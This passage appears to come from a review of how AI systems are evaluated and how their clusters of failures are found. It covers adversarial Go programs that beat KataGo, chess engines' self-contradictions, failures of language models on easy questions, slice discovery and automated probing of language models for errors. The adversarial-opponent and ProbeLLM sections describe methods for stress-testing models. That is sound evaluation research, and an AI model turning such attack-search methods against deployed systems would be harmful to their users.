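| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

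Large contradictions were rare, but the tests covered enough positions to find some. The rotation check alone found about 180 positions with a difference above 0.5. Fluri and colleagues generated the positions for that check artificially, without pawns, and such boards are uncommon in master games. The other three checks used positions from a database of chess games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that allowed a checkmate. Its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after that move.

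Stockfish, the other leading engine, also gave contradictory evaluations. Eight times as much search reduced Leela's failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those that produce the largest contradictions. With the strongest setting they tried, this found up to nine times as many failures. A random sample can therefore understate how many errors a targeted search would find.

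These results are weaker evidence of a failure cluster than the games against KataGo are. The checks identify mistaken evaluations, but the mistakes may have little in common apart from the check that exposed them. The experiment also did not show that a weak player could steer a game into such a position and win.

### Language models at the chessboard

Language models' chess results depend heavily on whether the test uses puzzles or whole games. C1-4B, a language model trained on chess puzzles, found the right first move in 48.1% of puzzles across a range of themes. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that another model played 1,000 full games against Stockfish, limited to a rating of 2000, and drew 12 and won none. Its score of 0.6% corresponds to a rating of about 1110.

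This is partly because a whole game requires many acceptable moves in a row. A player with a 95% chance of avoiding a losing mistake on each move has only a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without one. Someone solving a puzzle also knows that there is a winning tactic to find, whereas most positions in a game have none.

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained several versions of a small language model, KinGPT, on different kinds of positions. The version trained on puzzles chose a correct move in 81.7% of positions from 300 checkmate puzzles. The version trained on positions from Stockfish's games did so in 2.2%, and only 28.3% of its answers were legal moves. The amount of training may explain much of this gap, since the puzzle version learned from 13.3 million positions and the other from about 55,000.

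A further version, trained on both kinds of position, did better than C1-4B on puzzles with 20 different themes, although C1-4B is about 160 times larger. Tang argues that such high puzzle scores come largely from matching patterns and do not show that a model understands chess. KinGPT does solve new puzzles, but this is little evidence of how it would play a whole game. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated playing strength. The others tested skills such as solving puzzles or keeping track of the pieces.

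When researchers do report a rating, it often depends on very few opponents. ChessLLM's developers based its rating on 100-game matches against Stockfish's three weakest levels, and the model could make up to ten attempts at each move. Tang calculates a performance rating of 1530 from those matches. That rating is weak evidence of how well the model would play against other opponents, or with only one attempt at each move.

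*CHSM8* shows how a rating from one opponent can mislead. In 1,000 games each against Stockfish, the chess programs Otter and ChessLFM (using search) earned ratings of 2021 and 2001. Two models built for the study, PLAYER-BASE and PLAYER-CARLSEN, earned 1890 and 1903. Based on these ratings, PLAYER-BASE should score about 32% against Otter, but in direct games both PLAYER models beat both Otter and ChessLFM.

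*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) used a wider range of opponents, eight engines of different strengths, but only 32 games per model. Its main model, QUEEN, finished more than 600 Elo points above a general-purpose model labelled SOL. The researchers used the Elo formula to convert this gap into an expected win rate of 97.4%, since the models played the engines and not each other. This estimate may well be close to the truth, but the reversals in *CHSM8* are a reason to check it with direct games.

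Language models also do worse in some phases of a game than in others. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from early 2026 play each other at chess, with 40 games per pair, and used Stockfish to estimate who was winning after each move. The models were roughly level in the opening, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middle of the game. Illegal moves were concentrated late in games, especially for weaker models. A model had four attempts at each move and lost the game if none was legal.

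The models nearly always chose the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the games covered only a narrow part of chess. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second tournament with games starting from 20 popular openings, and the overall ranking was similar. The narrow selection of instances seems to have had little effect on the comparison between models, though a model could still be weak in one opening without the overall ranking showing it.

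In the same study's poker matches, GPT-5 mini finished last, losing far more chips than any other model, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had the highest chess rating. Chip totals and match wins can differ because a player can win many matches narrowly and lose others by a lot. Even so, someone who knew only the overall poker ranking would have expected Gemini to win most of their matches.

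More recent testing saves money by playing fewer of the games in which such an upset would appear. Plomecka and colleagues stop scheduling games between two models once they are confident which model is stronger. Pairs more than 500 rating points apart played 15.5% of the maximum number of games, compared with 95.6% for closely matched pairs. The maximum in chess was 40 games per pair, so 15.5% would be about six games.

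This works well for ranking. The researchers replayed the method on an earlier chess tournament of 18 models and recovered almost the same order from 1,462 games as from all 6,120. But if a strong model had an unusual weakness against a much weaker one, six games might not reveal it. A model that should win 99% of games but actually wins 80% would still win all six about a quarter of the time.

### Do hostile opponents count?

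Defenders of ratings can object that KataGo's attackers are not representative opponents. Ratings are meant to predict games between players who are trying to play well, and KataGo's rating predicts those games well. Go players had used the program for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before they did. Finding the ring strategy took a lot of computation and unrestricted access to KataGo's evaluations.

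Shin's match gives the objection some support. He spent months studying KataGo and stood to earn a 50-million-won bonus for each win, yet the account of the deciding game describes territorial play. A player who knows that a program has had a weakness may still be unable to exploit it in the current version, particularly after the program has been trained against it for years.

Once opponents know about a weakness, they choose the instances. An ordinary rating averages over the opponents a program happens to play, but an opponent who only wants to win will look for the instance where the program's expected result, ψ(π, μ), is lowest, among those the opponent knows how to bring about. Publication of the ring strategy gave KataGo's opponents a new instance to choose, although the program had not changed.

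An invented example shows how much the choice of opponents matters. A program scores 95% against players who are all rated 2000, which gives it a rating of about 2511. If one player in 50 learns a trick that always beats it, its score falls to 93.1% and its rating to about 2452, a drop that few people would find alarming. If half of the players learn the trick, its score falls to 47.5% and its rating to about 1983.

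The objection holds for someone who uses KataGo to review their own games. They aren't trying to fool the program, so large rings will seldom appear and the rating describes its usefulness fairly well. The objection also applies more strongly to the chess engines, because Fluri and colleagues did not develop a way for weak players to win by using a contradictory evaluation.

A Go program that beats champions can still lose to an opponent who has something to gain and can study it first. A Go expert learned the winning strategy from the attacking program's game records, without needing its computing power, and other players soon used the strategy to beat other programs. Developers can train against each published attack, but Tseng and colleagues repeatedly found new versions that worked. If a program will face such opponents, its results against an earlier attacker are poor evidence of safety,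 so evaluators have to train a new attacker against the version that people will use.

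## Language models: hard instances solved, easy ones missed

KataGo's weakness stayed hidden until researchers trained a program to find it, but language models fail easy questions in ordinary use. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail at "Add 3913 and 92". The user may get the right answer by typing "3913 + 92 =" instead.

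The study is out of date, since its newest models are from 2023, but its design is still useful. It ranks every question by how hard people expect it to be, so an evaluator can see whether a model is safe to use on the questions people consider easy.

### Thirty-two models and five tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions or give answers people preferred.

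The models worked on five tasks. For each task, the researchers looked for a feature that matched people's expectations of difficulty, then converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. A rating of 35 means people expect about 35% of ordinary people to fail.

| Task | Instances | Feature used for difficulty | Example | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 | 35 |
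| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | Make a word from "efe" | 18 |
| City geography | 2,341 | How little known the city is | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto | 92 |
| Science | 1,544 | Human ratings | What light does when it shines through a diamond | 37 |
| Text transformations | 730 | Length of the texts and number of edits | Extract the domain from an email address | 39 |

The researchers gave every model each question in 15 phrasings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. This produced about 4.2 million answers, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers are refusals, excuses and text that does not answer the question.

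### Success fell with difficulty, but easy questions were not safe

The models succeeded less often on instances that people consider harder. This correlation was high for every model family and task except BLOOM on addition, so people's sense of difficulty is a useful guide to where a language model will fail.

Yet the models almost never had a range of easy questions that they answered without error. The researchers split each task into 30 levels of difficulty, and no LLaMA model answered 60% correctly even at the easiest level. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier science questions, but it still failed some of the simplest anagrams, geography questions and text transformations. It improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

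The two findings are compatible. A characteristic curve can slope downwards, as it should, and still be too low for easy questions. If a model solves 85% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and someone picks one of each at random, the model will fail the easy one and pass the hard one 6% of the time (0.15 × 0.4).

But "easy" did not mean the same thing in all five tasks. The three geography questions that Zhou and colleagues give as examples have ratings from 92 to almost 100, so most people would expect to fail them. A failure at the easy end of that task is much less surprising than a failure on a three-letter anagram.

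The study also scores each model for "difficulty concordance". A model gets the top score if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it, so a model that fails everything also gets the top score. The raw models scored better than the ones with further training, but part of the difference may come from the further-trained models no longer failing nearly everything. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about early models, which failed at addition so often that nobody relied on them.

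### What the 15 phrasings add

Asking the same question in several ways helps separate failures that depend on the wording from those that depend on the question. Let ψ be the share of the 15 phrasings of one question that get a correct answer, and let s be the average of ψ over all questions. If one phrasing succeeds, another randomly chosen phrasing of that question succeeds with probability s + Var(ψ)/s. If one fails, another fails with probability (1 − s) + Var(ψ)/(1 − s).

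Zhou and colleagues average these two chances and rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. They call it prompting stability, and it simplifies to

stability = 100 × Var(ψ)/(s(1 − s)).

This is the percentage of the total variance that lies between questions, as opposed to between phrasings of one question.

Larger models and models with further training were more stable. Their users no longer have to search for the right wording, but rewording also helps less when a question does fail. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a new phrasing corrects a failed answer 40% of the time if stability is 50, and only 16% of the time if stability is 80. Some phrasings also did better than average on hard questions and worse on easy ones, so a user who chooses a prompt because it worked on a hard question may lose accuracy on easy ones.

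### People checking the answers

Errors on easy questions would matter less if people caught them. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' answers and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to mark a wrong answer as correct.

The only safe regions, where people rarely accepted wrong answers, were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check. With an anagram, for example, anyone can see whether a word uses the right letters. In the other tasks, people often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as difficult.

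The models' behaviour made their answers harder to check. Raw models often produced text that was clearly not an answer. Models with further training more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. Models did not reliably avoid more questions as difficulty rose, so a confident answer was little evidence that the question was within the model's ability. The researchers suggest that training had penalised hedged answers.

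Most participants were not experts. A chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry, but many people who ask a language model a chemistry question are not chemists.

### How far the 2024 result still applies

Zhou and colleagues excluded models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and they acknowledge such models might behave differently. Two weeks before the study came out, OpenAI released o1, which reasons step by step before answering.

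In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya Coll described trying example prompts from a study of language models' reliability on o1-preview by hand. He saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner said that anagrams, additions and geography are particularly difficult tasks for a language model, and doubted that many people use language models for them.

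Haya's informal trial does not show whether there was a range of easy questions on which the newer model made no errors. To find out, an evaluator has to ask current models easy questions many times.

### An exam made of easy questions

In November 2026, a Google DeepMind team led by Oran Kelly (not the Kelly of the breast-screening study) published *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

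The prompts form 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as an original question, called the seed, and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. The models attempted each prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code.

Two measures describe what happens over several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If ψ is the chance of success on one prompt and the attempts are independent,

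pass@k = 1 − (1 − ψ)^k and pass^k = ψ^k.

With ψ = 0.75 and four attempts, pass@4 is 99.6% and pass^4 is 31.6%. Pass@4 is the relevant measure for someone who can check the answers and keep the best one, and pass^4 for someone who wants to leave the system running unattended.

An evaluator can estimate pass^4 from six recorded attempts. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts out of six. If one attempt failed, only five of those choices exclude it, so the estimate is 5/15, or 33%.

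Kelly and colleagues extend both measures to families. A model achieves family pass^4 only if it succeeds in all four attempts on all four prompts, which takes 16 correct answers. Family pass@4 is more lenient and requires only that the model solve the family at least once.

The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on family pass@4 but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models 18.6%.

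### Why the errors must cluster

A family score of 85.8% is lower than a single-try score of 97%, but much higher than it would be if errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt. With a 3% risk of error per answer, all 16 answers would then be correct only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), and with a 2% risk, 72%. The lowest score among the top five was 80.5%, so their errors cannot be spread evenly over the prompts, and a few prompts must account for a large share of them.

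Astra's errors are strongly clustered. Its error rate on a single try was 2.2%, so a set of 16 answers contains 0.35 errors on average (16 × 0.022). But only 7.6% of the sets contain any errors, so those sets average about 4.6 errors each (0.35/0.076). If every answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, about 30% of the sets would contain an error, and those sets would average 1.2 errors each.

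One prompt can contribute at most four errors to a set of 16, so an average of 4.6 means that Astra failed on more than one variant in some families. An unlucky wording can't fully explain those failures, because they persist when the wording, objects or layout change. Each of these families is a small failure cluster whose shared feature is whatever its variants have in common.

Chance in which families were chosen does not explain Astra's score of 92.4%. With 136 families, the standard error is about 2.3 points, and Astra would have scored about 70% if its errors had been spread evenly.

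Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the largest groups of wrong answers were mistakes about position, direction or path (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Visual errors are common partly because 316 of the test's 544 prompts include an image, but the figures imply that prompts with an image produced, on average, at least about twice as many wrong answers as prompts without one.

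### What the exam cannot measure

Kelly and colleagues gave each candidate seed prompt four times to each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They kept a prompt only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and reviewers agreed that a failure on it would look absurd. The categories came from widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by language models.

The exam therefore proves that such failures exist in the strongest models but doesn't measure how common they are. A 3% error rate on prompts with this history is a poor guide to the error rate on all the simple questions people ask, which is probably much lower. Estimating that rate would take a random sample of real questions.

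The filter was also loose in that a prompt needed only one error in 20 answers to pass. If every model had an independent 3% chance of answering a prompt wrong, that prompt would have passed 46% of the time. The selection alone therefore did not guarantee clusters, and the evidence for them comes from the later repeated attempts.

People also made mistakes on these questions. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models scored higher on a single attempt, although their figure covers the variants as well as the seeds. The human average gives no reason to expect that a person would get all 16 answers right in nearly every family.

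Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most jobs with many steps, because the errors compound. At 97% per step, a job of 23 steps would succeed about half the time. This estimate holds if every step is a new problem drawn at random from prompts like these, but not if the job repeats one kind of step, such as reading the same type of form 23 times. A model that reads the form well will usually finish that job, and one that reads it badly will fail almost every time. A trial on a few of the actual forms therefore predicts success better than the model's average accuracy does.

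### What "jagged" describes

People often call this unevenness "jagged". Kelly and colleagues trace the phrase "jagged frontier" to work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. They use it to describe a boundary of capability that includes highly technical tasks but excludes some that seem trivial. Their technical examples include a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

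The word covers two situations that need different evidence. A model that makes progress on Navier–Stokes but miscounts coffee mugs is uneven across tasks. This is surprising because a person who could do the first would seem certain to manage the second. But the only common measure of the two tasks' difficulty is how hard people find them, so a critic can say that counting objects in a picture is hard for this kind of machine.

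A model can also perform unevenly within one task, reading one neon sign correctly and failing on a near-identical one. This is harder to attribute to difficulty, since almost any measure would rate the two signs as about equally hard. The families in Humanity's First Exam test for this second kind of unevenness, which doesn't require a comparison with prize-winning mathematics.

"Jagged" is a fair warning about language models' abilities, but it fits almost any pattern of failure and does not help anyone predict the next one. A specific description, such as "often misjudges positions in pictures", is more useful.

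### Changing the names and numbers in a fixed problem

The variants in Humanity's First Exam can change several things at once. Other researchers have used templates for finer control. The best known are from GSM-Symbolic, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues rewrote 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark as templates. According to *LPDS* (2026), each template fixes the steps of the solution and treats the numbers, names and other details as parameters. For example, "Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5" could become "Tom buys 7 boxes of 9 eggs and breaks 8". In Burden's notation, a template is a small task and each version is one instance.

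Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models did worse on the new versions and took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant drop in only eight. Larger numbers in the new versions account for part of the drop in those eight.

If a model fails more often because the numbers are larger, its success is declining with difficulty as expected, and no order violation has occurred. Only a drop between versions of equal difficulty suggests a cause other than difficulty. The re-evaluation does not rule out such a drop in the other 12 models, because a real effect could be too small to detect with 100 templates.

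More recent experiments measure the effects of different changes separately. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) did this for school mathematics in several languages, with ten models. Changing the names of people and objects lowered scores by an average of 1.8 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 4.0 points for GPT-OSS 120B and 4.7 points for DeepSeek V3. Changing the numbers and also adding irrelevant context lowered scores by at least 6.5 points for every model except Gemini 3.0 Pro.

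Cosmetic rewording has little effect on strong models. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on reworded problems, GPT-5 lost less than 1% and two Claude models lost 3.27%. Changing the source of the problems had a much larger effect. One small model scored 86% on problems from the MATH benchmark but only 31% on problems from a mathematics competition site. The competition site's problems may be harder, so even a small drop on reworded problems is stronger evidence of an unexpected failure.

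Confusing variable names can do more harm in advanced mathematics. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) replaced the variable names in advanced problems with confusing ones and gave 100 of these problems to OpenAI's o3, which solved 48. When the prompt also told the model to change the variables back into clear symbols, it solved 58. If this gain is real, the confusing names made o3 fail at least ten problems it could otherwise solve. But a difference of this size could arise by chance (p = 0.077), and a longer version of the instruction raised the score only to 53.

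All these figures are also averages, so a four-point drop could mean that a model does slightly worse on every template or that it fails every instance of one template in 25.

### An irrelevant passage

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) measured a larger effect with 60 graduate-level economics problems. Each problem had a second version with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but changed neither the method nor the answer. Thirty-eight models attempted both versions five times each, with and without a request to explain the answer.

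The extra passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with it, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. The experiment shows that a model can solve a problem and then fail it when the only change is an added passage it should ignore. It does not test questions that people find easy, since the problems are hard and even the best model solved only 83.4% of the versions without the passage.

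Accuracy fell most on the problems that the models themselves rated as easy. This resembles an order violation but does not establish one, because a system's own rating is not an independent measure of difficulty. Accuracy may also have fallen less on hard problems because it was already close to zero. The hardest problem had a success rate of 0.3%.

The models got the version with the irrelevant passage wrong more often than the clean one, but on average they rated it as easier. Relying on a model's difficulty ratings to tell when it needs help is therefore risky.

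### Whether more reasoning closes the gap

Some reasoning helps a lot on simple text problems, but more adds little. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), GPT-5 scored 84 out of 100 on basic mathematics with minimal reasoning, 96 with low, and 97 with medium or high. OpenAI's o3 scored 97 at all three settings tested. This fits Haya's experience with o1-preview and suggests that reasoning models would do much better than GPT-4 on the kind of additions Zhou and colleagues used. But both models still made a few errors at every setting.

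Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning brought far smaller gains on visual perception than on text and symbols, probably because a model that misreads an object's position will reason from the wrong position, however long it reasons. *From Pixels to BFS* reports results consistent with this, as Claude Opus 4.7 did far better on mazes given as text than on the same mazes given as images.

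Reasoning did not protect models from irrelevant passages either. Akimitsu found no detectable difference in lost accuracy between models that reason by default and models without a reasoning mode. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points both with and without the extra passage, so the passage still lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount. Because Akimitsu ran every model in its default mode, the comparison is between different models, and a given model might still have done better with a larger reasoning budget.

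Reasoning did change how the models failed. A model without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer in all five attempts, while a reasoning model gave varying answers. A user who asks a reasoning model the same question twice therefore has a chance of noticing that something is wrong. A model without a reasoning mode will usually repeat its wrong answer, and the user may take the repetition as confirmation.

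## How failure clusters are found, and the data this needs

Researchers found most of the failure clusters described so far by varying a feature they already suspected. Knutson and colleagues added loops to mazes, and Akimitsu added irrelevant passages to economics problems. An evaluator who does not suspect a particular feature has only a table of instances and results, and needs a way to find the groups of instances on which the system does badly. Methods for finding these groups differ mainly in how much someone has to know about the instances beforehand.

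### Breaking results down by labelled features

The simplest method requires the value of each feature for every instance and the system's result on every instance. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that tested AI agents on problems from research into animal cognition. The paper analysed the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tests, in which an agent has to reach a reward in an open arena.

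An agent's success should depend on features that affect a task's difficulty, such as the reward's size, its distance, and whether it is in front of the agent or behind it. Features such as the reward's colour or whether it is on the left or the right should make no difference, so if success depends on either of these, greater difficulty cannot be the explanation.

For each agent, the researchers drew a grid with the reward's distance along one edge, its size along the other and a success rate in each cell. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar overall success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion's failures followed no clear pattern on this grid. Another grid showed that Sparklemotion did much better with rewards on one side than on the other. Across all 68 agents, the correlation between the reward's side and success was only 0.02,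 so averaging over agents would have hidden this weakness.

Regression handles all the features at once. In logistic regression, the evaluator looks for the weights b that best fit

ln(ψ/(1 − ψ)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the features of an instance and ψ/(1 − ψ) is the odds of success on it. A weight far from zero points to a feature that goes with success or failure when the other features stay the same. Because the formula adds up separate effects, it can miss a failure that needs two features together. To detect a system that fails only in mazes that are both large and looped, the evaluator has to add a term for the product x₁x₂.

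A decision tree, which splits the instances by one feature after another, can pick up such combinations without an extra term. Burnell and colleagues used a model of this kind to predict results they had kept out of the analysis. Predictions based only on each agent's average success were wrong 33.6% of the time. The error rate fell to 19.7% with all the recorded features, and to 20.6% with only size, distance and position (in front or behind).

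Part of that improvement comes from a weak baseline, which predicted pass or fail at random in proportion to the agent's past success. The mean squared error, which compares predicted probabilities with results, fell less sharply, from 0.176 to 0.148. The features still helped, but the agent's identity already explained a good deal of the results.

Labelled features have other limits. A grid shows only two of them at a time, but a failure can depend on more. The researchers point out that rain might cause trouble for a self-driving car only in fog and heavy traffic. Features can also be hard to separate when they occur together. Distant rewards in the competition tended to be behind the agent (a correlation of 0.66), so a failure on those tests could come from the reward's distance or its position. Most importantly, the method cannot find a failure cluster that depends on a feature nobody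 has labelled.

### Mapping instances in two dimensions

Instance space analysis also starts from labelled features, but puts many of them on one map. According to *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues introduced it to show which kinds of problem suit which algorithm, with the travelling salesman problem as an early example. The analyst needs the features of each instance and the results of several algorithms on it. If x is the list of an instance's features, its position on the map is

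(z₁, z₂) = Ax,

where A is a table of weights with two rows. As *PyHard* (2021) explains, the analyst chooses these weights so that the features and the algorithms' results change across the map in as straight a line as possible. Hard instances then tend to lie towards one side.

The analyst next marks each algorithm's "footprint", the region of the map where it does well. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) describes how to measure a footprint as a share of the map, after removing areas where good and bad results are too mixed. A hole inside a footprint is a possible failure cluster. Areas with no test problems show what the benchmark lacks. In *Instance Space Analysis for the Car Sequencing Problem* (2020), existing test problems lay mostly at the bottom of the map, and the researchers generated new ones that filled much of the rest.

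Reducing many features to two dimensions loses information. The car-sequencing map kept 88% of the variation in eight features, and the difference that affects how well a particular algorithm performs could lie in the other 12%. The researchers also tried three ways of drawing the map, each of which gave a different layout, and kept the one that spread the instances most evenly.

*Algorithm Instance Footprint* (2023) notes that the analysis favours features that predict performance on average across all algorithms, and that people interpret the map by eye. The analysis could therefore drop a feature that matters to only one system, like the side of the arena for Sparklemotion, before anyone sees the map.

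### Slice discovery

Often nobody has labelled the feature that defines a failure cluster. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes programs that look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment. Such programs often miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain yet, and the records may not show whether a drain is visible. Slice discovery searches for such groups, called slices, using only the images, the correct answers and the program's predictions.

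Domino, the method the paper introduces, first converts each image to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. It then clusters the images by their embeddings, correct answers and predictions together, so that each cluster contains images that look alike and produce similar mistakes. Finally, it compares each cluster with the embeddings of many phrases and describes it with the closest phrase.

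Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they already knew which group had poor results. It found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the group's exact name in 35%.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, planted weaknesses in image classifiers to see how many of them blindspot discovery methods would find. They trained the classifiers on simple artificial pictures and mislabelled some groups of those pictures, such as every picture with both a square and a circle. They then repeated the experiment with photographs, where a planted group might be pictures of elephants with people.

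| Method | Planted groups found, artificial pictures | Reported groups that were false, artificial pictures | Planted groups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The methods found far fewer groups in photographs, even though the standard there was more lenient. The researchers could not count false findings there, because the classifiers might have had other weaknesses that nobody had planted. All four methods also did worse when a classifier had several weaknesses, often because they merged two groups into one.

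A discovered slice can mislead even when its members clearly belong together. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors could return only the 10% it gets wrong, and an evaluator looking at those might conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people draw such false conclusions. They showed 15 computer science students slices of photographs from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked errors at random. Each student described in words the group on which the classifier seemed to fail. The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below normal.

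Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 73% of those for Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. A description that fitted most of the photographs in a slice was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. Three students saw each slice, and for slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three described the same group 25% of the time. For one slice they all wrote "broccoli on pizza" or an equivalent, but for 30% of the slices they gave three different descriptions.

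The remedy is to collect other members of the named group, including those the classifier gets right, and measure the success rate again. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that gathers all the examples fitting a given description. *GH-ESD* (2025) reverses the usual order for systems that locate objects in images. A language model first suggests possible causes of failure, and the method then finds matching instances and tests each suggestion statistically.

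Slice discovery is harder for generated text, where it is often unclear what counts as an error. *BehaviorBox* (2025) therefore compares two language models to find groups of text on which one does better than the other.

Evaluators can also group questions by which models fail them. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) did this for 1,253 questions that at least one leading model had failed. It used the passes and failures of 18 models and gave only a small weight to the wording of each question. Most of the 25 resulting clusters combined questions from more than one benchmark, and the clusters helped predict the weaknesses of models that Saban had left out when forming them. But questions that the same models fail may share no feature that a person could name, so someone still has to read the questions in each cluster.

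### Trees of skills

A language model can write the labels. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of skills from the questions in a benchmark. A language model describes the skill each question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content. The method converts these descriptions to embeddings, clusters them, and divides each cluster into smaller ones until every question has its own branch. The language model then summarises the skills in each branch.

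On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. The trigonometry problems may simply be harder, so this gap alone is not an order violation. A developer can still use it to see where more training might help.

The method identifies weak branches with a binomial test, which gives the chance of a result at least as low as the one observed if the true success rate were at some threshold. If the threshold is 60% and a model solves 16 of the 40 problems in a branch, that chance is under 1%. If it solves 4 of 10, the chance is about 17%, even though the success rate is also 40%. When all the sufficiently large sub-branches of a weak branch are also weak, the method reports the whole branch. Otherwise it searches within the branch for weak sub-branches, so that a weakness in abstract algebra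 is not reported as a weakness in all algebra.

Zeng and colleagues tested the tree on synthetic results with known weaknesses, and it generally recovered those weaknesses better than two earlier methods. They also sorted new questions into the weak branches. Accuracy on those questions was generally below the threshold too, which is good evidence that the groups were not accidents of one sample.

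A weak branch can also reflect a problem with the scoring. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low in a branch about ethical and inclusive communication. Many requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

The tree is unlikely to find failures unrelated to skill. For example, mathematics problems that contain an irrelevant passage would probably be spread across many branches, according to the mathematics they require, so no single branch would look especially weak.

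### Searching for new failures

All these methods depend on the instances that an evaluator already has. An active search creates new ones and uses each result to decide what to try next, as the trained Go opponents did with KataGo. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. A second language model starts from questions in an existing benchmark and writes new ones. It either changes the topic to look for new kinds of failure or slightly varies an earlier question to see whether a failure recurs. It can search the web and run code to check the correct answers.

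To choose which question to build on next, the search gives each candidate v a score,

E(v)/N(v) + β√(ln N(u)/N(v)).

N(v) is the number of new questions already generated from v, E(v) is how many of those the model failed, and N(u) is the number generated from v's parent. The first term raises the score of questions that have led to failures, and the second raises the score of those the search has rarely tried. Suppose 12 questions have been generated from a parent, 10 from one branch with 6 failures and 2 from another with 1 failure. If β is 1, the branches score 1.10 and 1.61, so the search tries the second one next, despite its lower failure rate.

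The method then clusters the failures by question and type of mistake. To describe a cluster, it compares failures at the edge of the group with similar questions the model answered correctly. This helps show where the weakness ends and helps guard against the zebra problem.

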